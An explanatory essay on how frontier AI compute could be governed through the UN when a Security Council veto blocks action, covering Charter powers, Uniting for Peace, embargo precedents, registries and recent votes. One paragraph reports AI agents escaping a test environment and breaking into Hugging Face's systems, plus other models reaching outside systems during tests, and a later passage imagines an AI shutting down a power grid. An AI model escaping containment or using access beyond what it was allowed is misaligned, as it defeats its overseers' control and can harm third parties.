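# Governing frontier AI compute when the UN Security Council is blocked by a veto

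## The veto, and what controls on AI compute would involve

The United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, gives the fifteen-member Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council can impose legal duties on every UN member on matters of peace and security, but any permanent member can block this by voting no, a power known as the veto.

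The Council has held formal meetings on artificial intelligence since 2023, and scientists, officials and some AI companies have asked governments to set joint limits on the most capable systems. Some proposals would do this by controlling compute, meaning the advanced chips, data centres and cloud capacity that developers use to train and run those systems. A Council resolution would be the most direct way to impose such limits on all states. But the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, both hold a veto, so anyone who wants international controls on compute has to ask which other bodies could authorise or coordinate them, and what would give those bodies the right to do so.

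### What the Council can do

Before the Council can use its coercive powers under Chapter VII of the Charter, it must determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has read the phrase broadly. In resolution 1540 of 2004 it treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat, without singling out a country. In resolution 2177 of 2014 it made the same finding about the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. A finding about frontier AI would be new, but hardly more unusual than the one about Ebola. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), French diplomats already argue that AI would fall within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise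 easier to obtain.

After that finding, the Council can choose its measures. Article 41 covers any measure short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic ties, and the Council has used it for arms embargoes, asset freezes and bans on selling nuclear equipment. A ban on shipping AI chips would easily fit under Article 41. If the Council judges such measures inadequate, it can authorise military action under Article 42, including a blockade.

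Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, including members that voted against a decision or had no seat on the Council when it was made. Under Article 103, duties under the Charter prevail over duties under any other treaty. If the Council orders a chip embargo against a country, a government that has promised that country not to restrict exports may stop the shipments, and the country cannot hold it to the trade agreement. The International Court of Justice provisionally took this view of Charter duties in 1992, when Libya invoked an aviation treaty against Council demands that it surrender the Lockerbie bombing suspects.

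Resolution 1540 is the closest model for a Security Council rule on compute. It orders every state to outlaw the acquisition of weapons of mass destruction by non-state groups and to maintain export controls on the materials involved. The resolution works through national law because the Council binds states and has no direct authority over companies. A Council rule on training runs would also reach OpenAI or Nvidia through laws that each government would have to write and enforce. Several governments complained in 2004 that fifteen states were legislating for everyone else, and they would have the same complaint about AI.

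### How one permanent member stops it

Under Article 27, the Council needs nine votes to pass a decision, and on anything other than a procedural question those nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto, a reading that the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain in votes on its peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. It has no such rule for Chapter VII, so a permanent member may veto a measure aimed at its own laboratories or chip makers.

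On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a United States draft resolution to extend for a year the mandate of a panel of experts that monitors sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour, two more than the nine required, and two abstained (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026).

The dispute behind that vote matters for any scheme that depends on inspection. In 2015 the Council suspended its sanctions on Iran and created a mechanism called snapback. If a party to the nuclear deal reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025. After the September vote, the British ambassador told the Council that the sanctions bind every UN member. Russia and China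 hold that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025. The sanctions committee has no chair and the panel has no experts because, according to diplomats cited by The National, China and Russia rejected all eight candidates the UN Secretariat put forward. Russia had already ended fourteen years of expert monitoring of North Korea with a veto in March 2024. A compute resolution could thus be vetoed when the Council first votes on it, and again whenever its inspectors' mandate comes up for renewal.

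A veto cannot keep a subject off the Security Council's agenda, because placing an item there is a procedural matter, which cannot be vetoed. A failed draft also leaves states' existing powers unchanged, so they can still license their own companies, restrict their own exports and sign treaties with one another. The veto does prevent the Council from imposing a duty on all states, overriding conflicting treaties or authorizing the use of force.

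### Compute, and why states could control it

Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, abbreviated as FLOP. Developers can estimate this number in advance. For today's language models, the usual rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training text), and then by six. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations.

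An outsider can also estimate a training run's compute from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a chip on sale since 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, a reasonable assumption for a large run, 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips ninety days. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be needed. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they ran can still calculate the maximum compute the operator could have used for training there.

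Compute is much easier to police than algorithms and data, which are information that people can easily copy. Advanced chips are physical objects that only a handful of factories can make, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them in buildings that use conspicuous amounts of electricity and cooling. These features make five main kinds of control possible, and most proposals combine several.

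- A chip registry records who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Owners report sales and transfers, and officials check serial numbers on site.
- A licence for large training runs obliges a developer to get permission before starting any run above a FLOP threshold. The authority can attach conditions, for example safety tests or security against theft.
- A cap sets a limit that nobody may exceed, on the size of a single run or on the quantity of chips that a company or country may hold.
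- Data-centre inspection lets officials, or instruments that they install, verify what a site contains and roughly what it is doing.
- An export ban stops chips, or the machines that make them, from reaching named countries, companies or sites.

These controls depend on one another. A licensing authority without a registry has to rely on developers to come forward, and a cap without inspection depends largely on voluntary compliance. The controls also need different governments to act. Only the state where a data centre is located can easily license or inspect it, whereas an export ban needs the cooperation of the few states through which the chips and chipmaking tools pass.

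The supply chain for AI chips runs through a small number of places. American companies design most of the leading chips and supply much of the design software. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and German firms provide the optics and lasers for them. Japanese and American companies make other essential factory equipment, and Japan is also strong in chemicals and silicon wafers. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the finished designs and does much of the packaging that joins processor to memory. Most of the memory comes from South Korea, and an American company also produces some. China refines several of the minerals the industry needs and is building its own supply chain, which still trails at the most advanced steps. Only the United States and China have a veto. Taiwan, which has the most important factories in the chain,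 is not a member of the UN, and China claims it as its own territory.

FLOP is a rough measure of what a system can do, which is what worries governments. As methods improve, developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so a threshold that caught only the most capable models in one year will miss equally capable ones a few years later. Copying a finished model requires no training run. A regulator would have to keep revising the threshold and would still need to test the systems.

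### Binding, recommending and coordinating

International bodies can act on compute in three ways. Much confusion about what the UN or any other organisation could do about AI comes from not distinguishing between them.

Binding a state means placing it under a legal duty. A state that ignores a binding decision violates international law, and other states can hold it responsible. The Council can bind all UN members, while a treaty binds only the states that have joined it.

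A recommendation urges states to act without obliging them. General Assembly resolutions on peace and security are recommendations, even when the Assembly meets under Uniting for Peace, its 1950 procedure for taking up a matter on which a veto has stopped the Council. The Council also makes recommendations, which lawyers distinguish from its decisions largely by the verb, since "decides" signals a duty and "calls upon" often does not. A recommendation can change what governments are willing to do and give them political cover, but it does not release them from their treaties. If withholding chips would break a trade agreement, a state that does so because the Assembly urged it to is still in breach, unless it has an excuse in the agreement or elsewhere in the law.

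Governments can coordinate without taking on an international duty. Under their own laws, they can adopt a common list of restricted chips, ask licence applicants the same questions, or tell one another which sales they have refused. Each member enforces the controls through its national law and can leave by changing that law.

Legally binding measures are not always effective. The Council's sanctions on North Korea are binding, yet Britain's ambassador accused Russia in September of helping the country evade them. An informal understanding among the few states that supply lithography machines could do more to slow a chip programme than a resolution that nobody enforces. But such an understanding cannot bind a state that has not agreed to it, which is a serious gap in a rule meant to cover every large training run in the world.

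### The Council's meetings in September and November 2026

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and its second in December 2024, convened by the United States, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Four of the Council's fifteen members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) signed a statement on AI and international security that Slovenia issued on 31 December 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

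In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported four cases in which its own models had reached outside systems during similar tests. In an essay that Puel published as *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, explained that these incidents led France, which held the Security Council presidency in September, to call a meeting. He described the meeting as the first step toward international regulation, which would take time.

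The meeting on 23 September was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Three of the four invited speakers ran AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told ambassadors that companies admit to catastrophic risks and have no convincing technical answer to them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for the licensing of frontier AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that no leader, company or nation could manage the technology alone, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that he considered the dangers grave enough to concern the Council and not only economy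 ministries. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for standards on risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting, and wanted accountable governments to shape them. Bengio's request is the closest of these to a compute control, while Altman's standards could be set through coordination alone.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, replied that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme of control", Anews reported. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he told the Council it should share good practice and that each country should regulate for itself, and that he dismissed the idea of a "global regulator".

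China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation and better regulation, and presented AI as an asset that all humanity shares. This does not amount to support for compute controls. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that Fu also attacked "certain major Powers" for guarding their technological lead through monopoly, and criticised states that band together against others in technology. Since China objects to existing restrictions in these terms, it is unlikely to welcome a Council power to cut off chips unless it is sure that the power will not be used against it.

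Russia's position gets less attention in this debate but is just as hard to reconcile with a binding rule. Its deputy representative said that states should decide on controls at the national level, and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). In the same report, Barrot calls for common rules and a global mechanism within the UN, and the British foreign secretary asks governments to ensure that AI is safe and its makers are open. On the public record, one permanent member wants global rules, one wants firmer regulation but has not specified a role for the Council, one favours cooperation on its own terms, and two want decisions to be made nationally.

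The Council returned to technology on 24 November, in an open debate on conflict resolution that Latvia's president chaired (SGGP, *Vietnam ready to join UN states in responsible use of emerging technologies*, 2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". In Xinhua's long account of the speech, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres said that the Council had a special duty to keep competition over technology from destabilising peace, but he did not ask it to order anything, and he mentioned data centres only for the energy and water they consume. Six days before the debate, an informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security met for the first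 time (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). An informal group can help members coordinate but cannot bind anyone.

No permanent member has vetoed a resolution on compute, and no state appears to have tabled one in the Council. The expectation of a veto is based on what governments have said. In the General Assembly, a committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. Members were divided even though the draft excludes military uses and would not be binding.

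### An example: the licensing draft

To compare what other bodies could do, suppose that several elected members of the Council propose a draft resolution with three operative paragraphs. In the first, the Council determines under Article 39 that training the most capable AI systems without independent safety checks is a threat to international peace. In the second, it decides under Article 41 that every state must prohibit training runs above 10^26 operations on its territory unless the developer holds a licence from a national authority that applies common standards. In the third, it decides that every state must prevent the export of advanced AI chips to any data centre that such an authority has not approved. Fourteen members vote in favour, but the draft fails because one permanent member votes against it.

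The two measures would hurt different governments. Licensing is the measure the United States has most clearly refused in advance, because common standards for American developers look very much like the global regulator that Kratsios rejected. The export rule would worry China more, because Chinese buyers depend on foreign suppliers for the best chips and Chinese officials would expect outsiders to judge which sites qualify. Russia could object to both on the ground that states should make such decisions. None of the three has commented on a text like this, and a government might accept terms in a negotiation that it has rejected in public.

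Who casts the veto also matters a good deal. If China does, the states that design and make the chips could still apply the export rule under their own laws, but they could not license a training run in China. If the United States does, the country where most of the leading developers work would stay outside the licensing rule. Its government is also the one whose cooperation any chip embargo would need most. In either case, a 2022 resolution known as the Veto Initiative requires the General Assembly to hold a debate within ten working days.

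## The General Assembly: recommendations, new bodies and votes

The case for taking compute to the General Assembly after a veto begins with its membership. All 193 UN members have one vote each, and none can block a decision alone. Supporters often treat that equality as fair in itself. It also means that countries without chip factories or leading laboratories would far outnumber those that have them when the Assembly voted on a rule for frontier AI. When the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI in 2024, China's ambassador Fu Cong called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. A vetoing state would find it harder to dismiss a compute proposal as its rivals' project if 130 governments had voted for it. States that already wanted to restrict chip sales could cite the vote when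 buyers complained.

### What the Charter allows

Article 10 of the Charter lets the Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations on it. Article 11 explicitly extends this to peace and security, and Article 14 lets the Assembly recommend ways to settle peacefully any situation that might harm relations between states. Article 13 requires it to encourage the development of international law, which is one basis for the treaty negotiations it has launched. The Assembly can use these powers without a war or a Security Council veto, so it could recommend at any regular session that governments license large training runs.

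Under Article 12 of the Charter, the Assembly may not make recommendations on a dispute or situation while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. Governments at first took this to mean that the Assembly had to stay away from anything the Council was considering. A note to the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 498 (V)* (1951) records that the Council removed the Korean war from its agenda in January 1951, the day before the Assembly voted on China's intervention there. The removal disposed of any objection under Article 12. Over the following decades, the two bodies came to work on the same crises in parallel. *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston, 2026) reports that the International Court of Justice has accepted this practice as consistent with the Charter. The Council's own meetings on AI would therefore not stop the Assembly from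 acting, but in practice the Assembly usually waits. *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 79th Session* (Gaston, Hinkhouse and Nickel, 2025) found that in 33 of the 45 conflicts and crises it examined, the Assembly held back until the Council had either passed a resolution or failed to because of a veto or the threat of one.

The more serious limit is in Article 11, which obliges the Assembly to refer to the Council any question on which "action" is necessary. The Court interpreted this rule in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, an advisory opinion of 1962. France and the Soviet Union, among others, had refused to pay for UN forces in Egypt and the Congo. The Assembly had created the force in Egypt, and the Soviet Union argued that only the Council could create one. The Court advised, by nine votes to five, that the costs of both forces were expenses of the organisation,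 which all members have to share. The judges reasoned that the Charter gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace, but not exclusive responsibility. They read "action" in Article 11 as coercive action, which only the Council can order. The force in Egypt was not coercive, because Egypt had agreed to it.

The Court also held that the Assembly can do more than talk. In a passage Gaston quotes, the Court wrote that some Assembly decisions have "dispositive force and effect". The budget is the clearest example, since members must pay what the Assembly assesses.

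The Assembly can recommend that a government license its AI developers, close a data centre or let inspectors in, but it cannot order any of these. In 1951 the Soviet Union insisted that only the Security Council could recommend an embargo, which is coercive for the target country. The Assembly has recommended sanctions many times since, and few governments now dispute its power to do so.

### Uniting for Peace, step by step

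The Assembly adopted Uniting for Peace on 3 November 1950, by 52 votes to 5 with 2 abstentions. The Soviet Union had ended its boycott of the Council that August and could again veto decisions on Korea, so the United States and its allies wanted a way around the veto.

The UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950) sets two conditions for using the procedure. The Council must have failed to exercise its primary responsibility "because of lack of unanimity of the permanent members", and there must appear to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Assembly decides for itself whether the second condition is met, so it does not need a Council finding under Article 39, which a veto would have blocked.

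Either the Security Council or a majority of UN members, 97 today, can then call an emergency session. In the Council, the votes of any nine of the fifteen members are enough (in 1950 it was seven of eleven), and no permanent member can veto the decision because it is procedural. The first emergency session was called this way on 31 October 1956, during the British and French attack on Egypt. Britain and France voted against sending the Suez crisis to the Assembly, but the Council sent it there by seven votes to two. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), the Council has used the procedure eight times and the Assembly five. The Council's latest referral, in February 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, was its first in forty years.

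If the Assembly is not already sitting, it can meet within 24 hours of the request. It considers the matter in plenary without first sending it to a committee. It can adjourn an emergency session and resume it later without waiting for another veto. The tenth emergency session, on the Israeli occupation of Palestinian territory, has stayed open this way since 1997.

Under Article 18 of the Charter, the Assembly needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a recommendation on peace and security. Only members "present and voting" are counted, so abstentions and absences don't affect the result. A vote of 90 to 40 is enough even if 60 other members abstain.

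Under the 1950 text, the Assembly may recommend "collective measures" in response to a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but it may recommend armed force only for the last two. Nearly every argument for controlling compute concerns a threat, something that may happen if developers train more capable systems without safeguards. So the Assembly could use the procedure to recommend a chip embargo, a licensing rule or inspections, but not an air strike on a data centre. Security Council Report counts only one use of the provision on force, the 1951 resolution on Korea, and scholars disagree about whether the Assembly did more in that case than endorse what the Council had already decided.

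Uniting for Peace gives the Assembly no new powers. As Gaston points out, resolutions passed in emergency sessions still rest on the Charter articles that apply in regular sessions. An Assembly resolution cannot add to the Assembly's powers because it cannot amend the Charter. An amendment needs ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

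The procedure offers speed and attention, which matter a great deal in a war but perhaps less for a rule on training runs. Every emergency session so far has dealt with a particular conflict or territory. A session on a technology would be new, and opponents would say that no identifiable threat had prompted it. The sponsors could pass the same text in a regular session with the same two-thirds majority. An emergency session would make more sense after an incident, for example if an AI system escaped its developer's control and shut down another country's power grid, and a permanent member then vetoed the Council's response.

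### The Veto Initiative

The Assembly adopted the Veto Initiative without a vote on 26 April 2022, two months after the invasion of Ukraine. Liechtenstein led the effort, and 83 states sponsored the text, including the United States, Britain and France. The Assembly must debate each veto within ten working days, unless it is already meeting in an emergency session on the same subject. The vetoing state may speak first. It does not have to explain its veto, but Security Council Report notes that every state to cast one since 2022 has spoken.

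Under the veto initiative, the General Assembly debates every veto, whatever the subject, so it would debate a veto of a resolution on AI compute. The debate doesn't need the nine Council votes or 97 Assembly votes that Uniting for Peace requires. But the initiative only requires a debate. To recommend anything, members must submit a separate draft and find the votes for it.

Members often don't propose a resolution in the Assembly after a veto. Gaston lists vetoes on twenty dates between May 2022 and April 2026. The Assembly took up six of them in emergency sessions and held fourteen debates under the veto initiative. Two of the fourteen took place in its 80th session, which ran from September 2025 to September 2026. The first followed a US veto of a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza, and the second followed a veto by China and Russia of a text on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Many speakers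 in the second debate called the vetoed text a missed opportunity, and the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, urged members to propose their own draft resolutions. Neither debate led to a resolution, and Gaston suggests that the Assembly may also have missed an opportunity.

A debate after a veto of a compute resolution would still have some use. None of the states likely to cast that veto has had to explain publicly why it would reject a specific licensing rule, and the sponsors would learn from an explanation what they could change.

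### Embargoes the Assembly has recommended

The Assembly already recommended an embargo on strategic technology to China in 1951. On 1 February that year, it found by 44 votes to 7, with 9 abstentions, that the government in Beijing had engaged in aggression in Korea, and it asked a committee to consider further measures. On 18 May it adopted resolution 500(V), which recommended the embargo, by 47 votes to none, with 8 abstentions, according to a United Nations table of votes.

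The wording of the Assembly's 1951 embargo recommendation would need few changes to cover chips. The text printed in Officiële Bekendmakingen (1951), the Dutch government's official publication, recommends that "every State" stop shipping arms, atomic energy materials, petroleum, strategic transport materials and items useful for making weapons to areas under Chinese or North Korean control. Each government was to decide which of its exports fell under the embargo, prevent traders from evading other states' controls, and report to the committee within thirty days. The Assembly set the purpose and left national authorities to draw up the lists and enforce them, much as modern export controls do.

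The Soviet Union and four allies refused to take part in the vote. The Soviet delegate, Jacob Malik, protested that the Assembly had no right to impose an embargo, the newspaper Dawn reported at the time. India, Indonesia, Egypt, Pakistan and Sweden were among those that abstained.

It is hard to say how much the resolution changed. Its preamble notes that several states had already acted, and according to the United Nations record, Canada's delegate told the committee that his government had already cut off strategic materials. The United States had stopped its trade with China in December 1950. The recommendation probably helped bring in hesitant governments, and it gave the embargo a UN basis that a group of American allies could not have supplied. But the Soviet Union kept supplying China, and in 1957 Britain relaxed its controls on China to match the looser ones it applied to the Soviet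 bloc.

The sponsors also benefited from an Assembly membership that no one could reproduce today. The UN had sixty members in 1951, most of them friendly to Washington, and the government in Taipei held China's seat, so Beijing had no vote and could not lobby from inside.

An Assembly recommendation can fail to stop trade when the main suppliers oppose it, as happened with South Africa. On 6 November 1962 the Assembly asked members to break off diplomatic relations with the apartheid government, close their ports to its ships, boycott its goods and stop exporting to it, including arms. The vote was 67 to 16, with 23 abstentions. The United States and Britain voted against and kept trading. The Security Council did not make an arms embargo compulsory until 1977, fifteen years later. According to Security Council Report, the United States, Britain and France, which all had strong economic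 ties with South Africa, jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. The Assembly's yearly resolutions, and the special committee it set up in 1962, kept apartheid on the agenda and gave campaigners material. This helped, but slowly, and governments may not have fifteen years to act on frontier AI.

The Assembly still makes such recommendations. In September 2024 it voted 124 to 14, with 43 abstentions, for a resolution on Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory. According to Gaston and colleagues, the resolution recommends sanctions and limits on products from Israeli settlements. Governments have followed it very unevenly.

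On this record, a recommended embargo is only as effective as the states supplying the goods want it to be. For chips, there are few such states. An embargo would affect buyers within months if the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea voted for it and acted on it, and if Taiwan's authorities cooperated despite having no seat in the Assembly. A majority of 150 could not make up for the opposition of those four states.

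### Bodies the Assembly can create

Article 22 of the Charter lets the Assembly create the subsidiary bodies it needs for its work. For governing compute, this power may be more useful than the power to recommend, because a new body can begin work without waiting for governments to change their laws.

The Assembly's most famous creation is the emergency force it set up during the Suez crisis. On 5 November 1956, it voted 57 to none, with 19 abstentions, to establish a command for the force, which would supervise the ceasefire. Troops began to arrive ten days later, and the British and French had left Egypt by Christmas. American financial pressure on Britain was a major reason they withdrew, but the force gave both governments a way to do so. It stayed for more than ten years. In May 1967 Egypt withdrew its consent, the force left, and war followed within weeks.

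This need for consent follows from the Court's distinction in *Certain Expenses*. As Gaston explains, a body the Assembly creates can operate on a state's territory only if that state agrees, because the Assembly cannot order coercive action. Uniting for Peace also required consent. It set up a Peace Observation Commission of fourteen states to report on areas of tension, but allowed the Assembly to send it only at the invitation or with the consent of the state concerned. Data centre inspectors would need the same consent, and a government that admitted them could later expel them.

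A body created by the Assembly can also investigate a country without entering it. In May 2014 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution to refer the war in Syria to the International Criminal Court. On 21 December 2016 the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create a mechanism that collects evidence of the most serious crimes in Syria and prepares case files for prosecutors. Russia argued that the Assembly had no power to do this. The Syrian government kept the mechanism's investigators out for eight years, so they relied on witnesses abroad, smuggled documents, photographs and other organisations' files. European prosecutors have used their material in trials. The mechanism cannot charge or arrest anyone, so its value depends on courts with those powers.

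An evidence body for compute could draw on satellite images of data centres, electricity records, shipping and customs data, company accounts and insiders willing to talk. From these it could identify large facilities and estimate how many chips they hold. To tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, it would need access to the site or the operator's logs, which would again require consent.

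The UN Register of Conventional Arms is a fairly close precedent for a compute registry. The Assembly set it up in December 1991 by 150 votes to none. Each year governments tell the UN how many tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other heavy weapons they have imported and exported. Because buyers and sellers both report, outsiders can compare their reports and spot a delivery that one side left out. A chip registry could work the same way, with exporting states reporting the advanced chips they ship and importing states reporting those they receive. Few states export these chips, so a handful of honest reports would cover most of the world's supply. The arms register also shows the weaknesses of this method. Reporting is voluntary, and nobody can check a state's figures on the spot. More than a hundred governments reported in the register's best years, but participation later fell a long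 way.

In August 2025 the Assembly set up two AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts are to assess risks, opportunities and impacts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for policy discussion. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that members adopted the terms by consensus. The panel reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report. It has no power to inspect, license or collect confidential data, and its mandate excludes military uses. The Assembly could ask the panel for narrower advice that a compute rule would need, such as which FLOP threshold still separates the most capable models from the rest and how often to revise it.

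The Assembly can put a registry on the UN's regular budget by a two-thirds vote, and members then owe their shares, but it has little practical power to make them pay on time. The United States and China together account for about 42 per cent of that budget, and the UN is already going through what Gaston calls a liquidity crisis. A member loses its vote in the Assembly only when its arrears reach two full years of contributions, so a government that disliked the registry could pay late for a long time before risking that penalty.

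### An opinion from the International Court of Justice

Under Article 96 of the Charter, the Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on any legal question without the Council's approval. The opinion does not bind states, but it sets out what the Court thinks their existing duties are, and most governments would rather not be seen to act against it.

The request on climate change is the most relevant example. In March 2023 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, without a vote, what international law requires of states to protect the climate. In July 2025 the Court found that states must use due diligence, including by regulating private companies, to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that a state that breaches this duty is legally responsible. The Assembly could similarly ask what a state must do to prevent AI systems trained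 on its territory from causing serious harm in other countries.

If the Court found a duty of care, governments would no longer need the Council to tell them that they must regulate their developers. A state harmed by a foreign AI system would have a better legal case, and a government that did not license developers would have to explain how it was meeting its duty. The Court's opinions can also support later Assembly votes. In September 2024, the Assembly relied on an opinion the Court had given two months earlier when it recommended sanctions on Israel.

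The Court would not, however, set a limit of 10^26 operations or decide which data centres may receive chips. The climate opinion took twenty-eight months, about the time it takes for several generations of AI models to appear. The judges might also answer in ways the sponsors did not want. The harms from climate change are well documented, but the gravest harms from frontier AI are still largely predictions, so the Court may say little about them.

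### Whether the votes exist

Past votes on AI in the Assembly and its committees give some idea of how much support a compute text would get. In February 2026, after the United States demanded a recorded vote, the Assembly appointed the science panel's members with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that texts on military AI have also drawn large majorities in committee. Russia's draft on AI governance, which the Second Committee approved on 24 November 2026, did far worse, according to figures in CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

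| Date | Subject | For, against, abstaining | Share of votes cast in favour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Creating the science panel and Global Dialogue | Consensus | No vote | United Nations |
| November 2025, committee | AI in the military domain | 166, 5, 5 | 97% | Klare |
| November 2025, committee | AI in nuclear command and control | 115, 8, 44 | 93% | Klare |
| February 2026 | Appointing the science panel | 117, 2, 2 | 98% | United Nations |
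| November 2026, committee | Russian draft on AI governance | 79, 57, 42 | 58% | CNews |

The resolutions in this table that won large majorities call for studying and discussing AI. The general military text urges states to discuss the risks and provides for a three-day meeting to exchange views. The text on nuclear command goes further and calls on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of their weapons, and forty-four states abstained. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports similar support for a resolution on a related subject. None of these texts would have required a government to turn away a buyer or stop a company.

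The United States has changed its position more than any other country. In 2024 it supported China's AI resolution and voted for a text on military AI. In November 2025 it voted against a similar military text because, its delegation said, the text risked creating "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". In February 2026 it called the science panel and the Global Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate. Since the United States objects even to a panel of forty scientists writing a yearly report, it will not vote for licences on training runs, at least under its present leadership.

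Russia's draft is more useful as a test, because governments disagreed about its substance. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Its thirteen points include support for the science panel and a warning against letting a few companies and states monopolise AI. The United States complained that it favoured particular technologies. Ireland, for the European Union, objected that the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue, according to EconoTimes. The draft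 goes to the full Assembly in December.

A simple majority is enough for the Russian text in the General Assembly because it concerns AI and development. A recommendation on peace and security would need two thirds of the votes cast, and 79 out of 136 is well short of that. The sponsors would have needed 91 of those 136 votes. If all 57 opponents had still voted against, the sponsors would have needed 114 votes, including 35 from the 42 states that abstained.

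Sponsors of a compute text might try to avoid the two-thirds requirement by presenting licensing as technology policy, which could pass by a simple majority. Opponents could then ask the Assembly to declare it an important question, which Article 18 also allows by a simple majority. If the sponsors succeeded, their recommendation would carry less weight because it would not claim to deal with a threat to the peace.

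The 79 votes also don't show support for compute control. Most of those governments were voting for wider access to AI, and a rule that kept advanced chips away from unapproved data centres would look to many of them like the monopoly they had just voted against. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China when the Assembly set up the panel, asked for equitable access and the full inclusion of developing countries in AI governance. Many of the states that voted no already restrict exports of advanced technology, but they might accept an export rule and still reject a UN role in writing it. A majority for compute control would need votes from both groups, and no text has yet proposed such control.

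Support also tends to fall once a resolution has consequences. On 2 March 2022, 141 states voted to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Five weeks later, only 93 voted to suspend Russia from the UN Human Rights Council, with 24 against and 58 abstaining. In November, 94 voted to recommend a register of the damage, with 14 against and 73 abstaining. All these resolutions cleared two thirds comfortably because doubtful states abstained. The most realistic route for a compute proposal is therefore to win perhaps ninety willing governments, rather than 129, and have many of the others abstain to stay out of a quarrel between great powers.

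### The licensing draft in the Assembly

Suppose the licensing draft fails in the Council by fourteen votes to one. The Veto Initiative guarantees a debate. If nine of the fourteen supporters want more than that, they can send the matter to an emergency session the same afternoon, and the vetoing state cannot stop them. They would more likely use the ten days to rewrite the text and count votes.

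Rewriting the resolution for the Assembly mostly means changing its verbs. In the first paragraph, the Assembly would express its view that training the most capable systems without independent checks appears to threaten international peace. It has made similar findings before, including its 1951 finding that China had engaged in aggression in Korea, but such findings do not trigger Chapter VII. The second paragraph would recommend, rather than require, that every state license training runs above 10^26 operations under common standards. Governments that agree could do this immediately, since they need no outside permission to regulate companies on their own territory. The third would recommend that states withhold advanced chips from data centres that no competent authority has approved, and could borrow the clauses on evasion and on reporting within thirty days from the 1951 embargo resolution.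 An exporting state that followed this recommendation could still breach its trade agreements.

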